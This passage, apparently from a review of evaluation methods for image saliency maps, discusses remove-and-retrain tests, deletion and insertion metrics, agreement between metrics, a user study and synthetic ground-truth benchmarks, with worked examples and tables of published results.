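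Hooker and colleagues' Remove and Retrain (ROAR) method computes a map for every training and test image and replaces the top-ranked share of pixels with the average colour. It then trains a new network on the altered training images, so that the altered test images resemble its training data, and measures its accuracy on those test images. Lower accuracy indicates a better map, because it means that the removed pixels held information that the rest of the image could not replace.

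They trained five networks for each setting and used two controls, a random ranking and an edge detector. These are the ImageNet results after removal of the top 90 per cent of pixels:

| Ranking | Accuracy of the new network |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Gradient, with signs | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% |
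| VarGrad | 10.4% |

SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both far outperformed the controls on all three photograph collections in the study. The three basic methods were worse than random, except that guided backpropagation was slightly better when only 10 per cent of pixels were removed.

The poor result for the basic methods depends on how signed scores are ranked. The main experiment ranked them from highest to lowest, so pixels with strongly negative scores came last and stayed in the image. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores first, which gives the same order as taking absolute values, all three methods became slightly better than random. The poor result therefore doesn't apply to the absolute-value gradient maps that people usually look at.

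Retraining also changes what the test measures, so a faithful map can get a poor score. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and the original network relies on only one of them. A faithful map highlights that dog, but after its pixels are removed, a new network can learn to use the other dog, so accuracy barely falls. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR can miss redundant features. They expect accuracy to drop sharply once all the redundant features are removed, which is why they test several levels of removal. Such a drop would reveal the redundancy, but not which of the features the original network used.

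### Class information in the shape of the mask (ROAD)

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that retraining can make a good map look bad. Suppose the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, and ROAR paints over it. The retrained network can then use the position of the painted area to classify the image correctly, so accuracy stays high and the map scores poorly.

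To see how much this matters on real data, they trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using only the masks of removed pixels and none of the pixels' colours. The network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for full images.

Their analysis uses mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For class $C$, mask $M$ and altered image $x'$,

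$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure, and the second is the information in the mask. The third term offsets the second, but only if the mask is hard to recover from the altered image. If the removed pixels are all filled with a single colour, a network can easily find them, so the third term is near zero and nearly all the information in the mask is added to the left side.

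Rong and colleagues therefore hide the mask. In Remove and Debias (ROAD), each missing pixel gets a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{direct}} x + \tfrac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}} x + \varepsilon$$

The first sum covers the four direct neighbours and the second covers the four diagonal ones. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, the program solves their equations together.

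With this fill, skipping retraining hardly changed the ranking of eight methods. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, and 0.94 when the least important were removed first. ROAD therefore omits retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds. ROAD also made the results of the two removal orders much more consistent with each other.

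ROAD can still produce images unlike the training data. It replaces removed pixels with an average of their neighbours, which works well when the pixels are scattered. But if a map highlights a whole dog, the fill turns the dog into a smooth smear.

### Why compact masks get better scores

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that ROAR scores depend heavily on how the removed pixels are arranged. On photographs of birds, they compared removing random pixels with removing a single random rectangle of the same total area. With 90 per cent of the image removed, retrained networks reached 62 per cent accuracy with the scattered pixels and 5 per cent with the rectangle. ROAR therefore scores the rectangle as far better, although neither control uses the model.

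They then blurred existing saliency maps without using the model or the image. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, this blurring can't add information about the model, so a better score doesn't prove that a map contains more such information.

Some improvements from blurring may still be real. Blurring adds no information, but it may correct some errors in a noisy map, just as averaging several noisy measurements of a temperature usually gives a value closer to the truth than a single measurement. The random rectangle is stronger evidence of a bias because it has nothing to correct.

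The bias could also explain some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels, so part of their advantage could come from compactness rather than faithfulness. How much is unknown, but comparing each map with a similarly compact control would help to separate the two. Song and colleagues recommend reporting a map's total variation, a measure of how sharply neighbouring values differ, alongside its ROAR score.

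### Fine-tuning on random masks (F-Fidelity)

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune the network (train it a little further) on images with random parts missing, to try to make altered images familiar to it without letting the maps influence the training. The masks don't come from any attribution method, so they can't leak the class the way ROAR's do, and the same fine-tuned network can be used to compare every method.

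The test then removes a random portion of the top-ranked pixels and never removes more of the image than the network saw missing during fine-tuning. If the map's top set has $s$ of the image's $n$ pixels, fine-tuning removed at most a share $\beta$ of the image, and the test would ideally remove a share $\alpha$ of the top set, the share it actually removes is

$$\alpha^{+} = \min\left(\alpha,\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

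For example, an image might have 1,000 pixels and a top set of 400, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Half of the top set is 200 pixels, but the limit is 100, so the test removes 100 randomly chosen pixels from the set. The score is the drop in accuracy, averaged over images and random draws.

To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to saliency maps, so that the maps had a known order from best to worst. F-Fidelity recovered this order perfectly in three of four image experiments with a ResNet. In the fourth, which used Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, F-Fidelity recovered the order only partly, with a correlation of −0.60, where −1 is perfect. ROAR ranked the same maps in almost exactly the reverse order, with a correlation of 0.99.

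This check works only if the original maps were good enough for noise to make them worse. It also compares versions of the same map, which is probably easier than comparing maps from different methods. F-Fidelity still tests a modified network, so if fine-tuning makes the network rely on more of the image, a map that was faithful to the original network may not be faithful to the modified one.

### An example in which deletion and insertion disagree

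Even if every altered image were familiar, deletion and insertion could favour different maps. Take an image with three patches and a model that scores 1 if A and B are both visible, plus 0.6 if C is visible. The full image scores 1.6. One map ranks the patches A, C, B, and another ranks them C, A, B:

| Test and order | Start | After 1 patch | After 2 | After 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion: A, C, B | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
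| Deletion: C, A, B | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Insertion: A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Insertion: C, A, B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

Deletion favours the order A, C, B because lower sums are better, while insertion favours the order C, A, B because higher sums are better. Ranking the orders by area under the curve would give the same result, because all the curves for a given test share a starting value and a final value.

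The two tests disagree because A and B raise the score only when both are present. Removing A alone eliminates the pair's contribution, so orders that start with A do better on deletion, and removing B next lowers the score no further. Adding A doesn't raise the score until B is also present, so orders that start with C do better on insertion. If each patch added a fixed amount to the score, the deletion curve would always equal the full score minus the insertion curve, and the two tests could never disagree about an order.

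The order A, C, B is the best possible for deletion and the worst possible for insertion. It is also an odd explanation, because A and B have identical roles but sit at opposite ends of the ranking. The exact Shapley values are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.6 for C, so a Shapley map ranks C first, which is the best order for insertion. Occlusion gives 1, 1 and 0.6. Its order, A, B, C, has the worst possible deletion sum, 2.8, even though each score equals the drop in the model's output when that patch alone is removed.

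*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that, on real images, sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion, and suggests that this is why RISE does so well on insertion. It treats deletion as the better test because the first steps of deletion stay close to the original image, while insertion starts far from it.

### Why one score per pixel can't always be right

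You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, prove that for some simple functions, no set of separate scores can predict the effect of every removal. Patches A and B on their own are the smallest case. Removing A costs 1 point, removing B costs 1, and removing both also costs 1. Scores $a$ and $b$ would therefore need to satisfy $a = 1$, $b = 1$ and $a + b = 1$, which is impossible. Whatever the scores are, the three errors add up to at least 1:

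$$|1-a| + |1-b| + |1-a-b| \ \ge\ \big|(1-a)+(1-b)-(1-a-b)\big| = 1$$

You et al. extend this to a product of $d$ features, which equals 1 only if all of them are present. They write the smallest possible total error as a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem, and use its dual form to get a lower bound. With a single product, a blank map, which scores every feature zero, is almost perfect for insertion, with a total error of only 1. For insertion they therefore need the sum of two products that share some features.

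The proof assumes that:

- each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and all are present in the image being explained;
- removing a feature sets it to 0;
- the predicted effect of changing several features is the sum of their scores;
- the total error covers every possible subset of features, whereas a deletion curve covers only the subsets along one order.

They computed the bounds for up to 20 features and conjecture that the total error grows exponentially with the number of features, but the number of subsets also grows exponentially. By their fitted formula, the total deletion error for 20 features is about 185,000 over roughly a million subsets. That averages about 0.18 per subset, down from 0.25 with two features. The result therefore shows that some error is unavoidable, but not that it is large for ordinary photographs.

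Scoring groups of features can eliminate the error. In the three-patch example, a score of 1 for the pair A and B and 0.6 for C correctly predict the effect of every removal, if removing either A or B loses the pair's whole score. You and colleagues prove that a polynomial whose terms involve $m$ different groups of features needs at most $m$ group scores. An ordinary saliency map cannot show such an interaction because it gives each pixel a single value.

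### Settings that must match before scores can be compared

Researchers still use deletion and insertion despite these problems. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), for example, reports both and warns that they test the model on inputs unlike its training data. Deletion scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same settings, and they often didn't.

The first choice is the **baseline**, the values that stand in for missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used zeros for deletion and blur for insertion, *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) uses blur for both, and *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses the average colour for both. The choice can decide the result for a particular image. For example, replacing a black object with a black baseline leaves the image unchanged, so deletion can't show whether the object matters to the prediction. Integrated Gradients has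 the same problem with a black baseline.

The **step size** and the stopping point also vary. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* replaces 1.8 per cent of the pixels at a time until none are left. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), other studies stop after 3.6, 30 or 50 per cent. Large steps can hide differences between maps. In the three-patch example, removing two patches at once gives the ranking A, C, B the same deletion curve as C, A, B.

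The order in which pixels are removed can reverse a ranking of saliency methods. Rong and colleagues tested four related methods by replacing pixels with a fixed colour and retraining the networks. A SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients ranked worst when the most important pixels were removed first, and best when the least important were removed first. A standard also needs a rule for signed scores, because squaring them changed the ROAR results considerably. It needs another for ties, which are common when every pixel in a superpixel has the same score.

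The **output measured** may be a probability, the class score before softmax, or accuracy over a whole dataset. Suppose a model has two classes with scores of 10 and 0, and removing a patch lowers the first score to 6. The score falls by 40 per cent, but the probability only falls from 99.995 to 99.75 per cent, and the predicted class doesn't change. The patch therefore looks important when measured by class score, but irrelevant when measured by probability or accuracy.

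A standard has to state whether the network is retrained, because this determines which network the result describes. Without retraining, plain deletion and ROAD test the network that the map is meant to explain, but on images it may handle badly. F-Fidelity tests a fine-tuned copy, and ROAR tests a new network that may have learned to use different evidence. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes to rank attribution methods across many settings instead of one. This can show whether a method's lead depends on a particular baseline or removal order, but a ranking that averages over tests of different networks would not describe any one of them.

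## Whether the metrics agree with each other and with what people learn

Deletion, insertion and the other tests score saliency maps, and researchers rank attribution methods by these scores. There is no correct map to check the rankings against, so researchers check whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image, whether different metrics give similar rankings, and whether control maps come last.

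Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed this approach from research on psychological tests. A test is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Reliability alone doesn't make a metric valid, but they argue that it is necessary.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Tomsett and colleagues treat each image as a judge who ranks the methods from best to worst. They use Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the judges agree:

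$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement among the ranks the same method receives on different images, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the ranks were assigned at random. For complete rankings without ties, the disagreement between two ranks is their squared difference.

Suppose Grad-CAM, LIME and RISE rank 1, 2, 3 on one image and 1, 3, 2 on another. The squared differences are 0, 1 and 1, so $D_o$ is 0.67. The average squared difference between any two of the six ranks is 1.6, so alpha is 1 − 0.67/1.6 = 0.58. If the second image reversed the order to 3, 2, 1, $D_o$ would be 2.67 and alpha would be −0.67.

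An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, 0 means the rankings agree no more than they would by chance, and a negative value means they disagree systematically. With many images, alpha is almost exactly the average rank correlation between the rankings from each pair of images. It then can't fall far below zero, because thousands of rankings can't all be opposites of one another.

### Consistency from image to image

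Tomsett and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and compared four methods on its 10,000 test images: vanilla gradient, gradient times input, DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values) and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP. They also included an edge detector. Two of their metrics delete up to 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels, starting with either the most or the least important. The third alters one pixel at a time and correlates the change in output with the pixel's score. They filled altered pixels with either the average colour or random colours:

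| Metric and fill | Alpha with the edge detector | Alpha without it |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first, average colour | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Most important first, random colours | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Least important first, average colour | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Least important first, random colours | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Single pixels, average colour | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Single pixels, random colours | 0.10 | 0.09 |

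Researchers often treat alpha values below 0.65 as unreliable, and every value here is well below that. The highest, 0.48, is partly due to the edge detector, which ranked near the bottom on most images. A poor method that nearly always ranks last raises alpha because it makes the rankings more consistent across images, while equally good methods that swap places lower it. Alpha therefore depends on the methods being ranked as well as the metric, so values from different studies aren't directly comparable.

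Alpha may also be low because an attribution method really is more faithful on some photographs than on others. In that case, even a perfect metric would rank the methods differently from image to image.

Nor does a low alpha make an average over many images unreliable. The Spearman–Brown formula, also from research on psychological tests, estimates how well the average ranks from one sample of $N$ images would correlate with those from another:

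$$r_N = \frac{N\alpha}{1 + (N-1)\alpha}$$

With an alpha of 0.13, the correlation is 0.13 for single images but 0.94 for samples of 100. A researcher can therefore still use such a metric to reliably find which method scores best on average, but it gives a doctor little help in deciding which map to trust for a particular scan.

*Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to 14 metrics and eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each dataset. The paper lists 17 attribution methods, although its text gives the number as 14. Alpha was low for most metrics, and no correctness metric that could be computed on all eight datasets was consistently the best. Most metrics were most consistent on MNIST and FashionMNIST, which contain small greyscale images of digits and clothes.

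Some metrics also remove random sets of pixels, so their scores for the same map vary from run to run. Gevaert and colleagues repeated one of them 100 times per image. On large photographs, removing random superpixels instead of random pixels gave a much higher signal-to-noise ratio, because 100 random draws cover the possible combinations of superpixels far better than those of pixels.

Alpha also depends on how the network was trained. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (Gomez and Mouchère, 2023) uses the same eight metrics to rank 12 methods on networks trained in different ways. On photographs of cars, a normally trained ResNet-50 gave an alpha of 0.07 on one metric and 0.61 on another. When Gomez and Mouchère also trained the network on partly masked or blurred images, with a loss that discourages overconfidence, the first value rose to 0.36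 but the second fell to 0.50.

Retraining the network with added images altered to fool it gave the largest average gain, 0.08 across all metrics and five datasets. This suggests that erratic behaviour on unfamiliar images causes some of the inconsistency, but probably not most of it. However, accuracy on a collection of bird photographs fell from 76.6 to 70.0 per cent, and the results describe the retrained network rather than the original.

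### Agreement between metrics

A ranking can be very stable and still depend on the metric. Tomsett and colleagues used 10,000 images, which gave very precise averages, but deleting the most important pixels first produced nearly the opposite ranking from deleting the least important first. Gradient times input and DeepSHAP did best in the first test, while the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best in the second.

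Part of the reason is again the treatment of signs. Gradient times input and DeepSHAP give some pixels negative scores, and the second order removes those pixels before pixels with scores near zero. The network was already more than 99 per cent confident on 59 per cent of the images, so removing evidence against the class could barely raise the output on them. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less, both methods did better than a random order.

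Across images, DeepSHAP's average drop in output when the most important pixels were deleted first had a correlation of 0.77 with its average drop when the least important were deleted first. This positive correlation means the two metrics tended to disagree, because a large drop is a good result under the first order and a bad one under the second. The images on which DeepSHAP did well under one order therefore tended to be those on which it did badly under the other.

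A likely explanation is that the model quickly loses its prediction on some images whichever pixels are removed. The scores of different methods also rose and fell together from image to image, with average correlations of 0.47 to 0.67 when the most important pixels were removed first. Much of the variation in deletion scores may therefore come from the image rather than the saliency map.

On ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues found low correlations between most pairs of metrics but fairly high ones, from 0.54 to 0.92, between versions of the same metric with different fills. They therefore recommend choosing one suitable fill instead of testing many.

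*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) recommends the opposite. The study scored nine attribution methods and three control maps with 14 metrics, using 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Changing the fill among black, white and two kinds of random values often changed the ranking of the 12 maps considerably. For two faithfulness metrics, one of them single-pixel deletion, Kendall's tau between two fills was sometimes below 0.2, which means that fewer than 60 per cent of the pairs of maps kept the same order.

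Gevaert and colleagues test whether the same images score highly with both fills, while Stassin and colleagues test whether the same methods do. The correlation across images can be high even when the methods rank differently, because photographs whose classification is easily disrupted can score highly with either fill. The correlation across methods is the relevant one for choosing a method, so comparing methods with only one fill is risky.

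When Stassin and colleagues filled masked pixels with black, no pair of faithfulness metrics correlated significantly on all three combinations of network and dataset. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, by Barr and colleagues, found that faithfulness metrics also disagree about the best explanation on tabular data. The difficulties of altering images therefore can't be the only cause of the disagreement.

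The same method can score best on one metric and worst on another. Using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Kowsar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of 11 methods (0.630) and the worst deletion score (0.165). But both tests ranked the four methods that Petsiuk and colleagues compared in the same order, so the tests' agreement on a few methods is a poor guide to their agreement on many.

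The largest study of this kind is LATEC, a benchmark with 17 methods and 20 metrics that Klein, Lüth and colleagues describe in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (NeurIPS 2024). They tested whether the metrics' ranks for a given method varied less than random ranks would. On images, the 11 faithfulness metrics passed this test in 44 per cent of cases, averaged over the 14 methods that don't rely on attention. About 10 per cent of cases would pass by chance.

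The faithfulness metrics agreed on Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, for all nine combinations of network and dataset, but never agreed on Occlusion. Occlusion's overall rank ranged from 2nd to 16th depending on the metric. A method that uses a transformer's attention weights came first on three metrics and last on another. Anyone who reports only one or two metrics could present Occlusion or the attention-based method as a success or a failure.

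Metrics that agree with each other aren't necessarily valid either. Klein and colleagues also used three complexity metrics, which measure how few pixels hold most of a map's importance, and these agreed in every case. But all three count each pixel separately, so Grad-CAM's single smooth blob gets a higher complexity score than scattered specks. Klein and colleagues consider this counter-intuitive and advise caution with the results.

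### Where control maps end up

Stassin and colleagues used random noise, an edge detector and a blurred spot in the centre of the image as control maps. They expected every faithfulness metric to rank these at the bottom, but none did so for all three controls on every network and dataset. Two versions of the deletion metric gave random noise a good rank on a ResNet-50. A metric that checks whether the output rises steadily as pixels are added ranked the central spot best on one dataset and worst on another.

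Random noise probably does well because scattered black pixels make a photograph unfamiliar to the network, whatever their order. The central spot may instead do well because covering the middle of a photograph can remove its subject. If the spot scores higher than an attribution method, the metric may be right and the method poor.

Control maps shouldn't rank last on every metric. The central spot should rank first for stability because it never changes when the image changes slightly. Random noise does well on tests that randomise the network, for the reason Binder and colleagues give. One stability metric also ranked the edge detector among the best methods, although edges shift when noise is added to the image. Stassin and colleagues treat this ranking as a fault of the metric.

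Gevaert and colleagues compared each method with a baseline map of random numbers. On MNIST, most methods did significantly better than the baseline on nearly every metric. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the three collections of larger photographs, methods with coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM and LIME, did better than the baseline on some metrics, while methods with fine-grained maps, such as DeepSHAP, did better on others. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of map may need different tests. They acknowledge that an edge detector would have been a stricter baseline.

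LATEC has no control maps. Klein and colleagues explain that they compare methods with one another and don't evaluate how faithful any single method is. Their top-ranked method could therefore, in principle, be only the best of a poor group.

### Whether rankings carry over to other networks and images

If a ranking held everywhere, researchers could look up the best method instead of testing methods on their own network. Klein and colleagues report that earlier studies gave conflicting verdicts even on Grad-CAM. The recent large comparisons disagree about whether rankings carry over:

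| Study | Methods | Metrics | Networks | Images | Do rankings carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gevaert and colleagues | 17 | 14 | One small network, two ResNets | Eight datasets, from 28 × 28 to 224 × 224 pixels | No, scores vary strongly by dataset |
| Klein and colleagues | 17 | 20 | Two convolutional networks, one transformer | ImageNet, retinal scans, aerial photographs | Mostly |
| Kowsar and colleagues | 11 | 6 | ResNet-50, ViT-Base, CLIP | ImageNet, ten medical datasets | No, they change with network and domain |

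Which of two saliency methods scores better can depend on the dataset. DeepSHAP runs an older method, DeepLIFT, with many baselines, which takes far more computation. Gevaert and colleagues found that on ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better than DeepLIFT on 60 to 80 per cent of images for most metrics. On MNIST, however, DeepLIFT scored better on most images for almost every metric.

Results of the weight randomisation test also varied by dataset. XRAI, which scores image regions by their Integrated Gradients, passed on MNIST, the dataset its inventors had used for the test. On other datasets, its maps from trained and random networks had an absolute rank correlation above 0.2, which Gevaert and colleagues count as a failure.

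Klein and colleagues found only small differences between rankings for different datasets or networks. They and Gevaert and colleagues disagree less than they seem to, because Klein and colleagues limit their claim to data of similar size and character, and Gevaert and colleagues also saw fewer differences among their three collections of large photographs than among their smaller images. Klein and colleagues also make exceptions for Grad-CAM and its relatives, whose ranks shift between network types, and for LRP.

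For images, methods that average over many baselines did well in LATEC. DeepSHAP had the best average rank for faithfulness (4.8 of 17). Expected Gradients came second (5.9) and had the best average rank for stability (4.2). KernelSHAP, which practitioners favoured most in the study by Krishna and colleagues, had an average rank of 14.3 for faithfulness.

A comparison by Kowsar and colleagues, presented at a CVPR 2026 workshop, suggests that the ranking of saliency methods depends strongly on the network. They averaged each method's rank over six metrics: insertion, deletion, infidelity, stability, and two that track the network's confidence or accuracy as parts of a blurred image are restored. SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50 but near the bottom on ViT-Base, where Grad-CAM ranked first. Occlusion ranked first on CLIP, although CLIP and ViT-Base have similar architectures, so training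 may also matter.

They also report that the best method changes with the medical domain, but this evidence is weaker. The ultrasound results, for example, come from a single dataset with 156 test images. If six metrics ranked 11 methods at random, a typical method would have an average rank of about 6, but the best would average roughly 3.5. The best average ranks reported for ultrasound were 3.83, 3.67 and 4.00 on the three networks, so chance alone could have put those methods first.

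The published figures also contain inconsistencies. The main table ranks vanilla gradient first for ultrasound on ResNet-50, while the supplement by Kowsar and colleagues ranks Occlusion first. In the supplement's ImageNet results and its ResNet-50 results on medical images, the two metrics based on restoring a blurred image have identical values, so each average counts one result twice. On two of the medical datasets, the ResNet-50 assigned nearly every image to one class, and these two metrics gave all 11 methods a score of 0.500.

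The evidence for differences between networks is stronger, because it comes from 11 datasets instead of one. Grad-CAM's average rank on ViT-Base across all the domains was below 4, while the best average rank expected among 11 randomly ranked methods is about 5. This also fits the exception that Klein and colleagues made for Grad-CAM. A published ranking is a reasonable way to choose which methods to try on a similar network with similar images, but it doesn't replace testing them there.

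### What people learn from the maps

All of these metrics are computed without human participants. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared them with what people can do with the maps. They analysed answers from 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Each participant saw maps from only one method: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME.

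The maps explained a ResNet-50's predictions for 12 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For each class, participants saw three photographs with their saliency maps and estimated what percentage of the class's images the network would classify correctly. They then judged which of six more photographs the network would classify correctly. At the end, they rated their trust in the maps and in the network, and their satisfaction with the explanations.

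| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Trust in the maps (out of 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Share of the map inside the object's box (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

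Grad-CAM helped people most. Its advantage in estimating accuracy was statistically significant against both LIME and guided backpropagation, but for single photographs it was significant only against LIME. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven metrics. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, so participants' ratings did not show which maps had helped.

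The study probably understates the lead of guided backpropagation. Kares and colleagues treat low values of one metric, sparseness, as a sign of a concise map, which ranks Grad-CAM best on that metric. Stassin and colleagues describe sparseness as a Gini index, which rises as importance becomes concentrated in fewer pixels. If the software used that formula, guided backpropagation had the most concise maps on both complexity metrics and was best on five of the seven metrics overall.

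These results may mean that the metrics don't measure what makes a map useful. Kares and colleagues support this reading with a second analysis, which related each metric to participants' errors across classes. Better deletion scores were associated with smaller errors for guided backpropagation and LIME. But better insertion scores were associated with larger errors for LIME, as were more stable maps for both Grad-CAM and LIME. They conclude that the metrics can't replace user studies. They also cite Colin and colleagues (2022), who found no link between faithfulness metrics and how well people could anticipate a network's predictions.

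The evidence from this second analysis is weak. There were only 12 classes, and every participant in a group saw the same maps. The statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, so it treated several hundred answers about 12 sets of maps as much more independent than they were. A few classes whose accuracy was unusually easy to guess could produce significant results in either direction. Two of the surprising associations involve sparseness, and they would match expectations if the metric's direction was misread.

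The other reading is that the participants' tasks don't test faithfulness. To estimate a network's accuracy on ostriches from three maps, participants have to guess how often it finds the ostrich and how hard the class is. A coarse blob over the bird may make the first guess easier than a drawing of its edges, whether or not the blob covers the pixels the network used. The text system that Jacovi and Goldberg imagine, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, would do very well on such a task without being faithful at all.

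The presentation may also have helped Grad-CAM. Its maps lay over a clearly visible photograph and LIME's lay over a faint one, while guided backpropagation's maps had no photograph behind them. All participants saw the original image above each map, but Kares and colleagues accept that this difference in backgrounds could explain part of the result.

It is also unclear whether any of the maps helped people or made them worse at the task, because no group worked without them. Kares and colleagues describe error rates of 37 to 40 per cent as only slightly better than chance. A ResNet-50 classifies about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly, so if the photographs in the study were typical, a participant who ignored the maps and always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about a quarter of the time.

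The study gives good evidence that a high score on these metrics doesn't guarantee a useful map, since the method with the best scores was not the one that helped people most. It gives no evidence about whether Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation is more faithful. Kares and colleagues suggest that guided backpropagation may suit audits in which faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. But its maps of ordinary photographs stay nearly the same after much of the network is randomised, which is a strong reason not to use it for such audits, whatever its deletion score.

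A user study could test something closer to faithfulness by asking people to predict, from the map, how the network's output will change when a region is covered. The researcher can check each prediction by covering the region and running the network. One group would need to see an edge detector's output instead of a saliency map, and another no map at all, to show how much people can predict from the photograph alone.

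## Benchmarks in which the important region is known

Some researchers get around the lack of a correct map by building images or networks for which they know at least part of the right answer in advance. *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviews 16 such benchmarks for images.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two regions that could count as the "right answer" for a saliency map. The first is the region that determines the correct label, which researchers know because they made the images. The second is the region that affects the network's output, which a faithful saliency map shows.

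Most of the 16 benchmarks supply only the region that determines the label, and researchers infer from the network's high accuracy that it uses this region. But a network can be accurate while using only part of the region. For example, a network that tells squares from circles may respond only to corners, in which case a faithful map would leave out most of each square. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that an answer derived from the data is not guaranteed to match what an imperfect trained network does, and argues for testing on models built by hand.

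### Images with controlled objects

BAM, which Yang and Kim published in 2019, consists of objects pasted into photographs of scenes, such as a dog in a bedroom. One network learns to name the object and another learns to name the scene. On the same image, the dog should get a higher score in the object network's map than in the scene network's. An edge detector fails this test because its output is the same for both networks. The test only compares the dog's scores in the two maps, so it doesn't require knowing which of the dog's pixels matter.

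*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated scenes and a network that answers questions about them, such as the colour of a particular cube. It defines the important region in two ways, as the object the question is about or as all the objects in the scene. The narrow definition could penalise a faithful map, because the network may have to examine other objects to find the right one. The wide definition could reward a map that simply highlights every object.

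*Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), a survey, describes the two scores that Arras and colleagues proposed. For a known region $G$ of $K$ pixels and a map with scores $r_p$,

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} r_p}{\sum_p r_p}, \qquad \text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|\text{top } K \text{ pixels} \cap G|}{K}$$

Rank accuracy and mass accuracy can differ widely. Suppose the region has 100 of an image's 10,000 pixels, and a map gives each pixel in the region a score of 2 and every other pixel 0.1. Rank accuracy is perfect, but mass accuracy is 0.17 because the many small scores outside the region add up.

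In one of the CLEVR-XAI tests, LRP had an average rank accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.53 for Integrated Gradients and 0.52 for Guided Grad-CAM. When the test included only regions larger than 1,000 pixels, Guided Grad-CAM's accuracy rose to 0.68, while LRP's barely changed. Much of LRP's lead over Guided Grad-CAM therefore came from small regions.

FunnyBirds, which Hesse and colleagues published in 2023, measures the right answer on the network itself. Its images show computer-generated birds with interchangeable beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails, and each of 50 species has its own combination. To find out how much part $S_j$ matters, the researchers remove it, fill in the background behind it, and record the change in the network's output:

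$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Some of the training images also show birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble ones the network was trained on, unlike those in ordinary deletion tests. The measured importance is valid even if the network often misclassifies birds, because it describes that network's behavior.

However, it describes only the effect of removing one part at a time. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing one of them changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero. A Shapley map would give each part half the credit, and the benchmark would count this as an error even though the map correctly measures a different quantity.

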